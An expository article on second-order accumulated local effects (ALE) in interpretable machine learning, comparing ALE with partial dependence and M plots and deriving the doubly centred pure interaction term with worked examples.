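# Separating Main Effects from Pure Interactions in Model Explanations: Second-Order Accumulated Local Effects

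## Main effects, interactions and the problem of correlated features

Accumulated local effects (ALE) are a method for describing how the output of a prediction model depends on one or two of its inputs. The method is part of interpretable machine learning, the field concerned with models too complicated to understand from their equations, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees. Apley and Zhu (2016, revised 2019) proposed ALE in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* as a replacement for the partial dependence plot, an older and popular tool that can be badly misleading when inputs are correlated. ALE gives a curve for the effect of each input and, for a pair of inputs, a surface for the effect they have only in combination. This surface is called the second-order effect, and understanding it requires careful definitions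 of the effect of a single input and the absence of an interaction.

The data form a table in which each row is an observation, with a response $y$ and a set of features $x_1, \dots, x_d$ (also called predictors) used to predict it. A learning algorithm uses the table to produce the fitted model, a function $f$ that takes a value for every feature and returns a prediction. For a yes-or-no response, the prediction may be a probability or the logarithm of the odds. ALE takes $f$ as given. In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) explicitly treat $f$ as fixed and set aside the fact that another sample of training data would have produced a different function. They also treat the quality of $f$ as a separate matter from the method. If $f$ is a poor model, an accurate explanation of it will still mislead anyone who wants to learn about the world.

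### Additive models and interactions

The easiest model to explain is an additive one, a sum of functions of single features:

$$f(x) = c + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

Here each $f_j$ is the main effect of its feature, the part of the output that depends on that feature alone. Plotting all $d$ curves shows the whole model.

Interactions are what spoil this. According to Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, two features interact in a function if the change in output from moving one of them depends on the value of the other. To check this, move $x_1$ from $a$ to $a'$ and note the change in the prediction. Do it once with $x_2$ at $b$ and once with $x_2$ at $b'$, keep all the other features at the same values $r$, and subtract:

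$$\big[f(a',b',r)-f(a,b',r)\big]-\big[f(a',b,r)-f(a,b,r)\big]$$

The two features do not interact in $f$ if this second difference is zero for every choice of $a$, $a'$, $b$, $b'$ and $r$. For a smooth function, the infinitesimal version is the mixed derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1 \partial x_2$, and the features interact if the average of its square is above zero.

Suppose two models predict the yield of a field, in tonnes per hectare, from whether the farmer irrigates and whether the farmer applies fertiliser.

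| | No fertiliser | Fertiliser | Effect of fertiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, dry field | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Model A, irrigated field | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Model B, dry field | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Model B, irrigated field | 4 | 6 | 2 |

In model A, fertiliser adds 1 tonne on either field, so the second difference is 1 − 1 = 0. In model B, it adds 1 tonne on a dry field and 2 tonnes on an irrigated one, so the second difference is 2 − 1 = 1 and the features interact. The second difference is the same if we start with irrigation, which in model B adds 2 tonnes without fertiliser and 3 tonnes with it, giving 3 − 2 = 1.

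Model B also shows that whether features interact can depend on the scale of the output. Fertiliser multiplies the yield by 1.5 on both fields, so if $f$ returned the logarithm of the yield, the second difference would be zero and there would be no interaction. The same can happen when an analyst switches a classifier's output from probabilities to log-odds. Two people can therefore correctly list different interactions for essentially the same model.

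A second difference that is zero everywhere has a useful consequence. Fix reference values $a$ and $b$ and rearrange:

$$f(x_1,x_2,r) = f(x_1,b,r) + \big[f(a,x_2,r) - f(a,b,r)\big]$$

The first term does not involve $x_2$ and the bracket does not involve $x_1$. So two features do not interact exactly when $f$ is the sum of a function without one of them and a function without the other, which is the form Friedman and Popescu give. The whole model need not be additive, since $x_1$ may still interact with a third feature. $f$ splits into a term for $x_1$ alone, $f_1(x_1)$, and a function of all the other features only when $x_1$ interacts with none of them. Friedman and Popescu then call $f$ additive in $x_1$.

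When $x_1$ interacts with another feature, the curve describing its effect depends on the values of the other features. A main effect then has to be some kind of average over those features, and the methods differ in which average they use.

### Three ways to draw the effect of one feature

Each definition fits on one line when there are two features, and $x_2$ stands for all features other than $x_1$ when there are more. Capital letters denote features as random variables, and small letters denote their particular values.

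Partial dependence (PD) goes back to Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation a gradient boosting machine*. It averages the prediction over the marginal distribution of the other feature, meaning its distribution in the whole data set regardless of $x_1$:

$$f_{1,\mathrm{PD}}(x_1)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_1,X_2)\big]$$

To estimate the partial dependence at $x_1 = 0.3$, an analyst sets $x_1$ to 0.3 in every row of the data, leaves $x_2$ unchanged, and averages the $n$ predictions. Repeating this for a range of $x_1$ values gives the partial dependence curve.

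The marginal plot, or M plot, averages over the conditional distribution instead, so that only the values of $x_2$ that actually occur together with the chosen $x_1$ count:

$$f_{1,\mathrm{M}}(x_1)=\mathbb{E}[f(X_1,X_2)\mid X_1=x_1]=\int p_{2|1}(x_2\mid x_1)\,f(x_1,x_2)\,dx_2$$

In practice, this means averaging the predictions for rows whose $x_1$ is close to 0.3. The name "marginal plot" is confusing because partial dependence uses the marginal distribution, and some software also labels PD plots as marginal plots.

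First-order ALE also uses the conditional distribution, but it averages changes in the prediction rather than the prediction:

$$f_{1,\mathrm{ALE}}(x_1)=\int_{x_{\min}}^{x_1}s(z)\,dz-\text{constant},\qquad s(z)=\mathbb{E}\big[\partial_1 f(z,X_2)\mid X_1=z\big]$$

Here $\partial_1 f$, the derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_1$, is the local effect, the rate at which the prediction changes when $x_1$ changes slightly. ALE averages it over the observations with $x_1$ near $z$ to get $s(z)$, then accumulates these averages from the lower end of the range up to $x_1$. The constant centres the curve so that its mean over the data is zero. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) explains that first differentiating with respect to one feature removes the main effects of all the others, and then integrating along the same feature restores its own.

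Many models, decision trees among them, have no useful derivative, and the estimator does without one. It cuts the range of $x_1$ into $K$ bins with edges $z_0 < z_1 < \dots < z_K$. For each of the $n(k)$ observations in bin $k$ it computes two predictions, one with $x_1$ at the right edge of the bin and one with $x_1$ at the left edge, while $x_2$ keeps the value it has in that row. It averages the differences within each bin and adds the averages up from the left, as far as the bin $k(x)$ that contains $x$:

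$$\hat g_{1}(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{k(x)}\frac{1}{n(k)}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{bin }k}\big[f(z_k,x_{i,2})-f(z_{k-1},x_{i,2})\big]$$

Subtracting the mean of $\hat g_1$ over the data gives the finished curve.

### A worked case: $f = x_1 + x_2^2$

If the features are independent, the three curves agree up to a constant. Apley and Zhu show how correlation makes them differ, using the function $f = x_1 + x_2^2$. They draw points uniformly along a segment of the line $x_2 = x_1$ and add normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each coordinate. We assume the segment runs from 0 to 1. A method for main effects should give a straight line of slope 1 for $x_1$ and a parabola for $x_2$.

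The M plot for $x_1$ is $x_1 + \mathbb{E}[X_2^2 \mid X_1 = x_1]$. Since $x_2$ stays close to $x_1$, the second term is close to $x_1^2$, and the curve is roughly $x_1 + x_1^2$. Between 0.2 and 0.8 it rises by about 1.2, twice the 0.6 that $x_1$ contributes. The M plot for $x_2$ is roughly $x_2 + x_2^2$, so each plot combines the effects of both features. The same problem occurs in regression as omitted variable bias, where a model that leaves out a relevant variable attributes its effect to the variables correlated with it. An M plot can even show an effect for a feature that has none, as Zhu and Apley point out in *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) and Package ALEPlot*. If the response depends on $x_1$ alone, correlation between the features is enough to make the M plot for $x_2$ slope. Friedman objected to conditional averaging for this reason in 2001, and hardly anyone defends M plots as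 a way to show effects.

Partial dependence gives $x_1 + \mathbb{E}[X_2^2]$, which is $x_1$ plus a constant of about one third. This is correct in theory, but computing it from a fitted model requires extrapolation. At $x_1 = 0.3$, the average includes predictions for every value of $x_2$ in the data, from $f(0.3, 0.02)$ to $f(0.3, 0.95)$ and beyond. Nearly all the training points with $x_1$ around 0.3 have $x_2$ between about 0.15 and 0.45, so about 70% of these predictions are for combinations unlike any in the training data. Extrapolating is harmless if $f$ is $x_1 + x_2^2$ everywhere, but a fitted model only approximates that formula, and only where there were data.

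ALE takes an observation such as (0.31, 0.28) and a bin from 0.30 to 0.32. The two predictions are 0.32 + 0.0784 and 0.30 + 0.0784, and their difference is 0.02. The $x_2^2$ term is the same number in both, because both predictions come from the same row, and it cancels. In general

$$(z_k + x_{i,2}^2) - (z_{k-1} + x_{i,2}^2) = z_k - z_{k-1}$$

and the sum of these steps is $x_1$ plus a constant. Apley and Zhu compare this to paired differences in experimental statistics, where measuring the same subject twice blocks out whatever is peculiar to the subject. The M plot has no such pairing. It compares the average over rows near 0.30 with the average over different rows near 0.32, and those rows have a larger $x_2$ as well, so the M curve rises by about 0.032 over the same bin instead of 0.02.

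The cancellation works for any function that is additive in $x_1$, however complicated the rest of the function is. For such functions, ALE and partial dependence both return the correct $f_1$ up to a constant. This property is called additive recovery, and M plots do not have it.

ALE still involves some extrapolation because it evaluates $f$ at bin edges, which are rarely observed values. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the design as reducing the problem. Every point ALE uses for a prediction lies within one bin width of a real observation, whereas partial dependence can move a row from one end of a feature's range to the other.

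### What flexible models do away from the data

How much extrapolation matters depends on the model. Hooker and Mentch (2019) prove in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives* that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, the partial dependence of a feature is a straight line with the fitted coefficient as its slope, whatever the correlations. Flexible models have no such guarantee. Hooker and Mentch generated a response that depended only on $x_1$, gave $x_2$ a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$, and fitted random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks to 100 samples of 200 points each. The forests reproduced the true pattern fairly well where there were data. In the empty corners their predictions also changed with $x_2$, because a tree with no observations in a corner predicts an average taken from one end of the data or the other. The neural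 networks' predictions away from the data varied widely from one fit to the next. Extrapolation therefore tends to add bias to a forest's partial dependence plot and variance to a neural network's.

Two experiments by Apley and Zhu show how this affects the plots. In the first, they took 200 points scattered around the line $x_2 = x_1$ as above, computed $y = x_1 + x_2^2$ without noise, and fitted a single regression tree. They grew the tree too large and then pruned it to 100 leaves, about the best size according to cross-validation (repeatedly fitting on part of the data and testing on the rest). The ALE curves were close to the true line for $x_1$ and the true parabola for $x_2$. The two M plots were nearly identical, and each mixed the effects of both features. Partial dependence was far too high at small values of $x_1$ and too low at small values of $x_2$.

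Both errors come from the tree's predictions in the corners. At (0.2, 0.9), where there are no data, the formula gives 1.01. But if the tree has reached that corner by splitting on $x_2$, the leaf covering it holds training points from around (0.9, 0.9), where the response is about 1.7. The partial dependence at $x_1 = 0.2$ averages in many such inflated values. In the opposite corner, at (0.9, 0.2), the same tree predicts too little because the leaf there holds training points from the low end of the data.

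The second experiment replaced the tree with a neural network of ten hidden nodes and added noise to the response, with a standard deviation of 0.1. This time Apley and Zhu repeated the procedure 50 times, with a new data set and fit each time. All 50 ALE curves stayed close to the truth for both features, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. The models were good by the usual standard. Their cross-validated $r^2$, the share of the response's variance that they predicted, lay between 0.965 and 0.975, and the noise limited the theoretical value to 0.972. Cross-validation could not have revealed this problem, because the held-out points lie along the same line as the training points, so the models' predictions in the corners are never checked.

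Both experiments favor ALE because the true function is additive and there are only two features, with an extreme correlation of about 0.97. They show that partial dependence can fail while ALE succeeds, but not how often this happens at milder correlations. In one sense, partial dependence made no error, since it correctly averages the fitted $f$, including in the corners. That average could be useful to someone who cares about how $f$ behaves on impossible inputs, for example when auditing a system that might receive them. But most people who draw an effect plot want to know how the model behaves on data like theirs, and including the corners distorts the plot for that purpose.

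Apley and Zhu fitted a neural network to 17,393 hours of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., using eleven features, several of them strongly correlated (such as month and temperature, or actual and "feeling" temperature). In the ALE plot, rentals rise with feeling temperature up to about 26°C and then fall. In the partial dependence plot for the same network, they keep rising, even above 40°C. The ALE curve is much more plausible, but that is the only evidence for it here, because with real data there is no true curve to compare against.

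Even a good ALE curve is easy to misread. Apley and Zhu recommend reading it as a chain of local effects, each valid for the observations in its own bin, and joined because a single curve is easier to look at than a row of separate slopes. In the toy example, the parabola for $x_2$ does not mean that the response would follow it if $x_1$ stayed at 0.3 while $x_2$ moved from 0 to 1. That path leaves the data almost immediately, and the response there is unknown.

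### When correlated features also interact

So far the target has been the same for ALE and partial dependence, and they have differed only in how well they hit it. An interaction changes that. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, worked out what each plot estimates for a model known exactly, so that extrapolation plays no part:

$$f = 200 + x_1 - 0.5\,x_2 + 0.1\,x_1x_2$$

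The features are normally distributed with means 10 and 50 and standard deviations 2 and 5. Increasing $x_2$ by one unit changes the output by $-0.5 + 0.1x_1$. The curves for $x_2$ are as follows.

| Correlation | M plot | Partial dependence | ALE, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | $228 + 1.94x_2 - 0.036x_2^2$ | $210 + 0.5x_2$ | $2.3x_2 - 0.018x_2^2$ |
| 0 | $210 + 0.5x_2$ | $210 + 0.5x_2$ | $0.5x_2$ |
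| 0.9 | $192 - 0.94x_2 + 0.036x_2^2$ | $210 + 0.5x_2$ | $-1.3x_2 + 0.018x_2^2$ |

Partial dependence gives the same straight line at every correlation. The ALE curve bends as soon as the features are correlated, even though $f$ has no $x_2^2$ term, because ALE uses the slope for the observations actually present. At a correlation of −0.9, observations with $x_2 = 40$ have an average $x_1$ of 13.6, so the local slope is 0.86. At $x_2 = 60$, the average $x_1$ is 6.4 and the slope is 0.14. Accumulating these slopes produces a curve that flattens out.

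It is hard to say which of the two should be called the main effect. The partial dependence line depends on the population only through the mean of $x_1$, which sets its slope at $-0.5 + 0.1 \times 10 = 0.5$, so a change in the correlation alone does not affect it. The ALE curve also depends on which values of the two features occur together. The same model can therefore have different ALE main effects in data sets with different correlations, which matters when comparing plots across samples. Apley and Zhu doubt that main effects mean much when features are dependent and interact strongly, and they consider the dispute largely academic because neither curve should then be read without the interaction surface.

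## How the pure interaction term is defined

Second-order ALE builds a surface from the second difference, which determines whether two features interact, much as first-order ALE builds a curve from slopes. Apley and Zhu average local interactions over the data, accumulate the averages across the plane of the two features, and then remove whatever either feature contributes on its own, which leaves the pure interaction term. Below, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two features, $R$ is all the other features, and we assume $f$ is smooth until we discuss decision trees.

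### From local interactions to a surface

The starting point is the mixed derivative:

$$\frac{\partial^2 f(x_1,x_2,r)}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}$$

The mixed derivative is the second difference over a tiny rectangle, divided by the rectangle's area. It measures how quickly the slope in $x_1$ changes as $x_2$ increases. It is zero for any term of $f$ that does not involve both $x_1$ and $x_2$, so taking it removes the constant, all the main effects and any interaction that lacks one of these features. In $f = 5 + 3x_1 + x_2^2 + x_1x_3 + x_1x_2$, for example, the last term has a mixed derivative of 1 and the others have a mixed derivative of zero.

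The result can still depend on the other features. If $f = x_1x_2x_3$, the mixed derivative is $x_3$, which varies from one observation to the next. The next step averages it over the observations that have the given values of both $x_1$ and $x_2$:

$$m(z_1,z_2)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial^2 f(X_1,X_2,R)}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}\,\Big|\,X_1=z_1,\,X_2=z_2\right]$$

As in first-order ALE, conditioning keeps the other features at realistic values. If the model has only two features, there are no others to average over, so $m$ is the mixed derivative.

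Averaging can hide an interaction. Suppose that in $f = x_1x_2x_3$ the third feature is independent of the other two. If its mean is 2, then $m = 2$ everywhere, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ appear to interact exactly as they would in $2x_1x_2$. If its mean is 0, then $m = 0$ and the surface for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is flat, although the second difference is nonzero for nearly every observation. A flat surface therefore means only that the interaction averages to zero over the other features, whereas Friedman and Popescu's definition of no interaction requires a second difference of zero at every setting of those features.

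The third step accumulates the averages over the rectangle between a lower corner $(a, b)$ and the point $(x_1, x_2)$:

$$h(x_1,x_2)=\int_a^{x_1}\!\int_b^{x_2} m(z_1,z_2)\,dz_2\,dz_1$$

The limits $a$ and $b$ lie at the bottom of each feature's range, for instance just below the smallest observation. Integration undoes the two differentiations, so that $h$ is in the units of the prediction again. We call $h$ the uncentred accumulation. For a model with only two features, the double integral has a simple closed form:

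$$h(x_1,x_2)=f(x_1,x_2)-f(x_1,b)-f(a,x_2)+f(a,b)$$

$h$ is one large second difference between the lower corner and the point of interest, so it is zero along the left and bottom edges of the plane.

### Double centring

The terms $f(x_1,b)$ and $f(a,x_2)$ are the reason $h$ cannot serve as the interaction. Each is a function of one feature, and each depends on where the accumulation began. In first-order ALE the starting point hardly matters, since moving it only shifts the whole curve up or down. Here it changes the shape of the surface. For $f = x_1x_2$ the mixed derivative is 1, and the accumulation is the area of the rectangle:

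$$h(x_1,x_2)=(x_1-a)(x_2-b)$$

Lowering $b$ by one unit adds $x_1 - a$ to this, which tilts the surface. A single new observation with an unusually small $x_2$ could therefore make the interaction look different, even though the model had not changed.

Apley and Zhu remove the one-feature parts by treating $h$ as if it were itself a fitted model and calculating its ALE main effects:

$$h_1(x_1)=\int_a^{x_1}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h(X_1,X_2)}{\partial x_1}\,\Big|\,X_1=z_1\right]dz_1$$

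$$h_2(x_2)=\int_b^{x_2}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h(X_1,X_2)}{\partial x_2}\,\Big|\,X_2=z_2\right]dz_2$$

They subtract both from $h$ and then subtract the mean of what is left:

$$g(x_1,x_2)=h(x_1,x_2)-h_1(x_1)-h_2(x_2)$$

$$f_{12,\mathrm{ALE}}(x_1,x_2)=g(x_1,x_2)-\mathbb{E}[g(X_1,X_2)]$$

This is the pure interaction term. Apley and Zhu call it doubly centred because it has a mean of zero over the data and its own ALE main effects are zero. Differentiating $g$ with respect to $x_1$ shows why the main effect of $x_1$ is zero. $h_2$ disappears because it does not involve $x_1$, leaving the slope of $h$ minus the average slope of $h$ among observations with the same $x_1$. Averaged over those observations, this difference is zero. The same argument works for $x_2$. Removing one main effect does not bring back the other, so a single round of subtraction is enough.

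*Interaction Decomposition of a Prediction Function* (Iwasawa and Matsumori, 2024) gives a shorter recursive form of the definition that covers effects of any order. To find the effect of a group of features, one takes the derivative with respect to all of them, averages and accumulates it, and subtracts every lower-order ALE effect of the result. This means subtracting the mean for one feature, and the mean and both main effects for two.

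The main effects to subtract from $h$ are those of $h$ itself, which are easy to confuse with those of $f$. Slides on the method from the engineering society IISE define the pure interaction as the double integral minus "its main effects and a constant", where "its" refers to the double integral. The main effects of $f$ do not contain the edge terms that the accumulation introduced, so subtracting them would not remove those terms. In the product example, subtracting the main effects of $f$ from $(x_1-a)(x_2-b)$ would leave $-bx_1 - ax_2$ in the supposed interaction.

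### Three surfaces for one pair of features

By now a pair of features has two surfaces, $h$ and $f_{12,\mathrm{ALE}}$. A third puts the main effects of $f$ and its average prediction back in:

$$f_{12}^{\,\mathrm{joint}}(x_1,x_2)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)]+f_{1,\mathrm{ALE}}(x_1)+f_{2,\mathrm{ALE}}(x_2)+f_{12,\mathrm{ALE}}(x_1,x_2)$$

The joint effect surface describes how the prediction varies with both features together, whereas the pure interaction term describes only the departure from additivity. For a model $f$ with only two features, the joint effect surface is $f$ itself, which follows from Apley and Zhu's decomposition theorem. With more features, the surface leaves out whatever the other features contribute beyond the average. The uncentred accumulation $h$ is an intermediate result and has no useful interpretation of its own.

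People who know partial dependence plots are likely to confuse the joint surface with the pure one. A two-feature partial dependence plot shows the average prediction when both features are set to given values, so it includes all the pair's effects up to second order, as Iwasawa and Matsumori point out. A second-order ALE plot normally leaves out the main effects. Lecture slides by SLDS LMU, a statistics group in Munich, illustrate this difference with bicycle rental data. The Python package scikit-explain also subtracts single-feature effects from its ALE plots but not from its partial dependence plots, according to its documentation page *2D Feature Effects*. The two plots can therefore look completely different even when the methods give consistent results for the model.

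Keeping the pure term separate is useful when there are many pairs. Zhu and Apley approximate a whole model by adding up its mean, all its main effects and pure interaction terms. With eleven features there are 55 pairs, and each feature belongs to ten of them, so adding up the 55 joint effect surfaces would count every main effect ten times.

### The product of two correlated features

The function $f = x_1x_2$ is simple enough to work through by hand. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be standard normal with correlation $\rho$. Normal variables have no smallest value, so let the ALE integrals start at any fixed numbers $a$ and $b$. The derivation uses $\mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid X_1 = z] = \rho z$, $\mathbb{E}[X_1 \mid X_2 = z] = \rho z$, $\mathbb{E}[X_1^2] = \mathbb{E}[X_2^2] = 1$, and $\mathbb{E}[X_1X_2] = \rho$, which is the average prediction.

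For the main effect of $x_1$, the local effect is $\partial f/\partial x_1 = x_2$. Among observations with $x_1$ near $z$, it averages $\rho z$. Accumulating gives

$$\int_a^{x_1}\rho z\,dz=\frac{\rho}{2}(x_1^2-a^2)$$

The mean of this over the data is $\rho(1-a^2)/2$. Subtracting it removes $a$, and by symmetry the main effect of $x_2$ has the same form:

$$f_{1,\mathrm{ALE}}(x_1)=\frac{\rho}{2}(x_1^2-1),\qquad f_{2,\mathrm{ALE}}(x_2)=\frac{\rho}{2}(x_2^2-1)$$

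For the interaction, the uncentred accumulation is $h = (x_1-a)(x_2-b)$, as above. Its slope in $x_1$ is $x_2 - b$, which averages $\rho z - b$ among observations with $x_1$ near $z$. The main effects of $h$ are therefore

$$h_1(x_1)=\frac{\rho}{2}(x_1^2-a^2)-b(x_1-a)$$

$$h_2(x_2)=\frac{\rho}{2}(x_2^2-b^2)-a(x_2-b)$$

When we subtract both from $h$, the terms $-bx_1$ and $-ax_2$ cancel:

$$g(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2-\frac{\rho}{2}(x_1^2+x_2^2)+\frac{\rho}{2}(a^2+b^2)-ab$$

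The first two terms on the right have means of $\rho$ and $-\rho$, which add up to zero. The mean of $g$ is then the constant made up of $a$ and $b$, and subtracting it gives the pure interaction term:

$$f_{12,\mathrm{ALE}}(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2-\frac{\rho}{2}(x_1^2+x_2^2)$$

The arbitrary limits have disappeared from all the final terms. Adding the four parts recovers the function:

$$\rho+\frac{\rho}{2}(x_1^2-1)+\frac{\rho}{2}(x_2^2-1)+x_1x_2-\frac{\rho}{2}(x_1^2+x_2^2)=x_1x_2$$

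The table compares the three surfaces at a few points, for $\rho = 0.8$ and $a = b = -3$.

| Point $(x_1, x_2)$ | Uncentred accumulation | Pure interaction term | Joint effect surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 25 | 0.8 | 4 |
| (−2, −2) | 1 | 0.8 | 4 |
| (0, 0) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, −2) | 5 | −7.2 | −4 |

The model makes the same prediction at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), but the uncentred accumulation is 25 at (2, 2) and 1 at (−2, −2), only because (2, 2) is further from the starting corner. At (2, −2), the model predicts −4. The average prediction is 0.8 and each main effect is 1.2, so the prediction without an interaction would be 3.2. The pure interaction term is therefore −7.2, which is lower than the prediction itself.

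The 2016 version of Apley and Zhu's paper misprinted the main effects in this example as $\rho(x_1^2-1)$ and $\rho(x_2^2-1)$ and the interaction as $x_1x_2-\rho(x_1^2+x_2^2-1)$, omitting the factor of one half. The 2019 version corrected this. The mistake is hard to spot because the misprinted terms also add up to $x_1x_2$ once the mean is included, and each has a mean of zero. However, the misprinted interaction does not satisfy the other part of double centring. Its slope in $x_1$ is $x_2 - 2\rho x_1$, which averages $-\rho x_1$ among observations with the same $x_1$, when it should average zero.

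Grömping's calculations for a linear model with an interaction independently confirm the factor. For normal features with any means and variances, she finds that the squared term in the ALE curve is half that in the M plot (0.018 against 0.036 in the earlier example). For $x_1x_2$, the main effects in the 2016 version are the centred M plots.

### Why part of a product becomes a main effect

It may seem odd that $x_1x_2$, the textbook example of an interaction, has main effects at all. An algebraic identity helps to explain it:

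$$x_1x_2=\frac{x_1^2+x_2^2}{2}-\frac{(x_1-x_2)^2}{2}$$

The first fraction is additive. If the features are almost perfectly correlated, $x_1 - x_2$ is close to zero for every observation, so the product nearly equals this additive function on the data. ALE assigns a share $\rho$ of the additive function to the main effects (apart from constants) and the rest of the product to the interaction. At $\rho = 0$, the whole product is interaction. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the pure interaction term approaches $-(x_1-x_2)^2/2$, which is nearly zero wherever there are data.

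The factor of one half has a similar explanation. Along the line $x_2 = x_1$, the product equals $x_1^2$ and has a slope of $2x_1$, because both features change at once. If $x_1$ changes while $x_2$ stays fixed, the slope is $x_2$, or about $x_1$, and accumulating it gives $x_1^2/2$. The M plot compares observations in which both features differ, so it shows the full $x_1^2$.

Correlation is not the only way for a product to acquire main effects. If the features are independent but have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, we can write

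$$x_1x_2=(x_1-\mu_1)(x_2-\mu_2)+\mu_2x_1+\mu_1x_2-\mu_1\mu_2$$

and only the first term is pure interaction. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) gives the general rule that a product is a pure interaction only if its features are uncorrelated and have means of zero. That paper, however, defines a pure interaction as variance that a group of features explains and no smaller group can, which is stricter than ALE's definition under correlation. In our example, the average of the ALE interaction term among observations with a given $x_1$ is

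$$\mathbb{E}[f_{12,\mathrm{ALE}}(X_1,X_2)\mid X_1=x_1]=\frac{\rho(1-\rho^2)}{2}(x_1^2-1)$$

With $\rho = 0.8$ this is about 0.43 at $x_1 = 2$, so knowing $x_1$ alone still helps to predict the "pure" term. Double centring removes the term's average slope at each value of a feature, but its average value can still vary because the typical $x_2$ changes with $x_1$.

Partial dependence instead averages $x_1X_2$ over the whole distribution of $X_2$, whose mean is zero, so both of its main effects are zero at any correlation. Its two-feature surface is $x_1x_2$, the same as the joint ALE surface, so the two methods differ only in how they divide that surface between main effects and interaction.

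Apley and Zhu argue that the ALE version can be more revealing. The local effect of $x_1$ is $x_2$. When the correlation is strong and positive, observations with positive $x_1$ mostly have positive $x_2$, so increasing $x_1$ usually raises their predictions. For observations with negative $x_1$, increasing it usually lowers them. A parabola shows this pattern, which a flat line would hide. With $\rho = 0.8$, about 91% of the observations at $x_1 = 1$ have a positive local effect, and about 91% of those at $x_1 = -1$ have a negative one. Apley and Zhu don't press the point far because they regard the dispute as largely academic.

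Grömping rejects the argument because she finds it counter-intuitive for a main effect to contain a correlation-driven part of the interaction. She adds that the same reasoning could defend M plots, which everyone rejects. She concludes that partial dependence is the only conceptually convincing choice, at least for models that extrapolate well. Her objection has some force, because $x_1x_2$ is a straight line in $x_1$ for any fixed $x_2$, so varying $x_1$ for a single observation never produces the parabola. But the comparison with M plots goes too far, because ALE mixes in the other feature only if the two interact, whereas M plots do so even in an additive model.

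The ALE curve better shows how predictions respond to small changes in $x_1$ for the observations that exist. Partial dependence is easier to interpret when comparing the same $x_1$ values across one fixed population, provided the model can be trusted at the feature combinations this requires.

### Trees and other models without derivatives

A decision tree divides the feature space into boxes and predicts a constant in each. Its mixed derivative is zero inside every box and does not exist at the boundaries, so the formulas above would find no interaction in any tree. Apley and Zhu avoid this by defining the accumulation with finite differences. They divide the range of each feature into $K$ bins, which gives a grid of cells, and take the second difference of $f$ across the four corners of each cell. Call it $\Delta_{km}(R)$ for the cell in bin $k$ of $x_1$ and bin $m$ of $x_2$. The uncentred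 accumulation is the limit as the bins become narrower:

$$h(x_1,x_2)=\lim_{K\to\infty}\sum_{k=1}^{k(x_1)}\sum_{m=1}^{m(x_2)}\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_{km}(R)\mid X_1\in\text{bin }k,\;X_2\in\text{bin }m\big]$$

Here $k(x_1)$ and $m(x_2)$ are the bins that contain the point. The main effects of $h$ use finite differences in the same way, and the rest of the construction is unchanged.

For smooth functions, the new definition agrees with the old one. By the mean value theorem, the second difference across a cell, divided by the cell's area, equals the mixed derivative at some point in that cell. As the cells shrink, the sum converges to the double integral. Apley and Zhu prove this assuming that the mixed derivative and its conditional average are continuous, and that the limit exists and does not depend on how the bins shrink.

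For functions with jumps, they show that the first-order limit exists under suitable conditions and equals an ordinary integral plus the average jumps at the discontinuities. They give no matching result for pairs of features and assume that the limit exists. The missing result doesn't matter for a tree with only two features, because neighbouring second differences cancel and the sum reduces to the same four-term expression as before, whatever the grid.

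Iwasawa and Matsumori use finite differences for a related purpose. When a function is discontinuous, they interpret a zero mixed derivative as meaning that every second difference is zero.

Let $f$ be the smallest tree with an interaction: it is 1 if both features are above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Let the features be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The second difference is 1 in the cell containing the corner at (0.5, 0.5) and zero in every other cell. The accumulation jumps from 0 to 1 at that corner however fine the grid is, so $h$ equals $f$ in this case.

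The main effect of $h$ for $x_1$ is a step at 0.5. Crossing the step raises $h$ by 1 only for observations with $x_2$ above 0.5, which are half of those near the step, so its height is 0.5. The main effect for $x_2$ is the same. After centring, each main effect is −0.25 below the step and 0.25 above it. The average prediction is also 0.25.

| Region | Average prediction | Main effect of $x_1$ | Main effect of $x_2$ | Pure interaction term | Prediction |
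|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Only $x_1$ high | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Only $x_2$ high | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Both high | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

The tree's prediction is nonzero in only one of the four regions, but the pure interaction term has the same magnitude in all four because it corrects the additive prediction, which is off by 0.25 everywhere.

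Correlation affects the split between the terms here too. Suppose both thresholds are at 0.8. If the features are independent, 20% of the observations near $x_1 = 0.8$ have $x_2$ above 0.8, so the main effect of $x_1$ is a step of 0.2. If $x_2$ equals $x_1$ plus a little symmetric noise, about half of the observations there have $x_2$ above 0.8, and the step grows to about 0.5, although the tree is the same.

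## What the decomposition guarantees, and how other decompositions differ

Double centring removes the main effects from the interaction of one pair of features. Apley and Zhu prove that the same separation works for a whole model, with ALE effects of every order:

$$f(x)=\sum_{J\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}} f_{J,\mathrm{ALE}}(x_J)$$

The sum runs over every set $J$ of features. The empty set contributes the average prediction, single features contribute main effects, pairs contribute pure interaction terms, and larger sets contribute interactions of higher order. If we compute the ALE effect of the set $J$ on the component $f_{J,\mathrm{ALE}}$, we get the same component back, while the effect of any other set on it is zero. No other way of writing $f$ as such a sum has this property.

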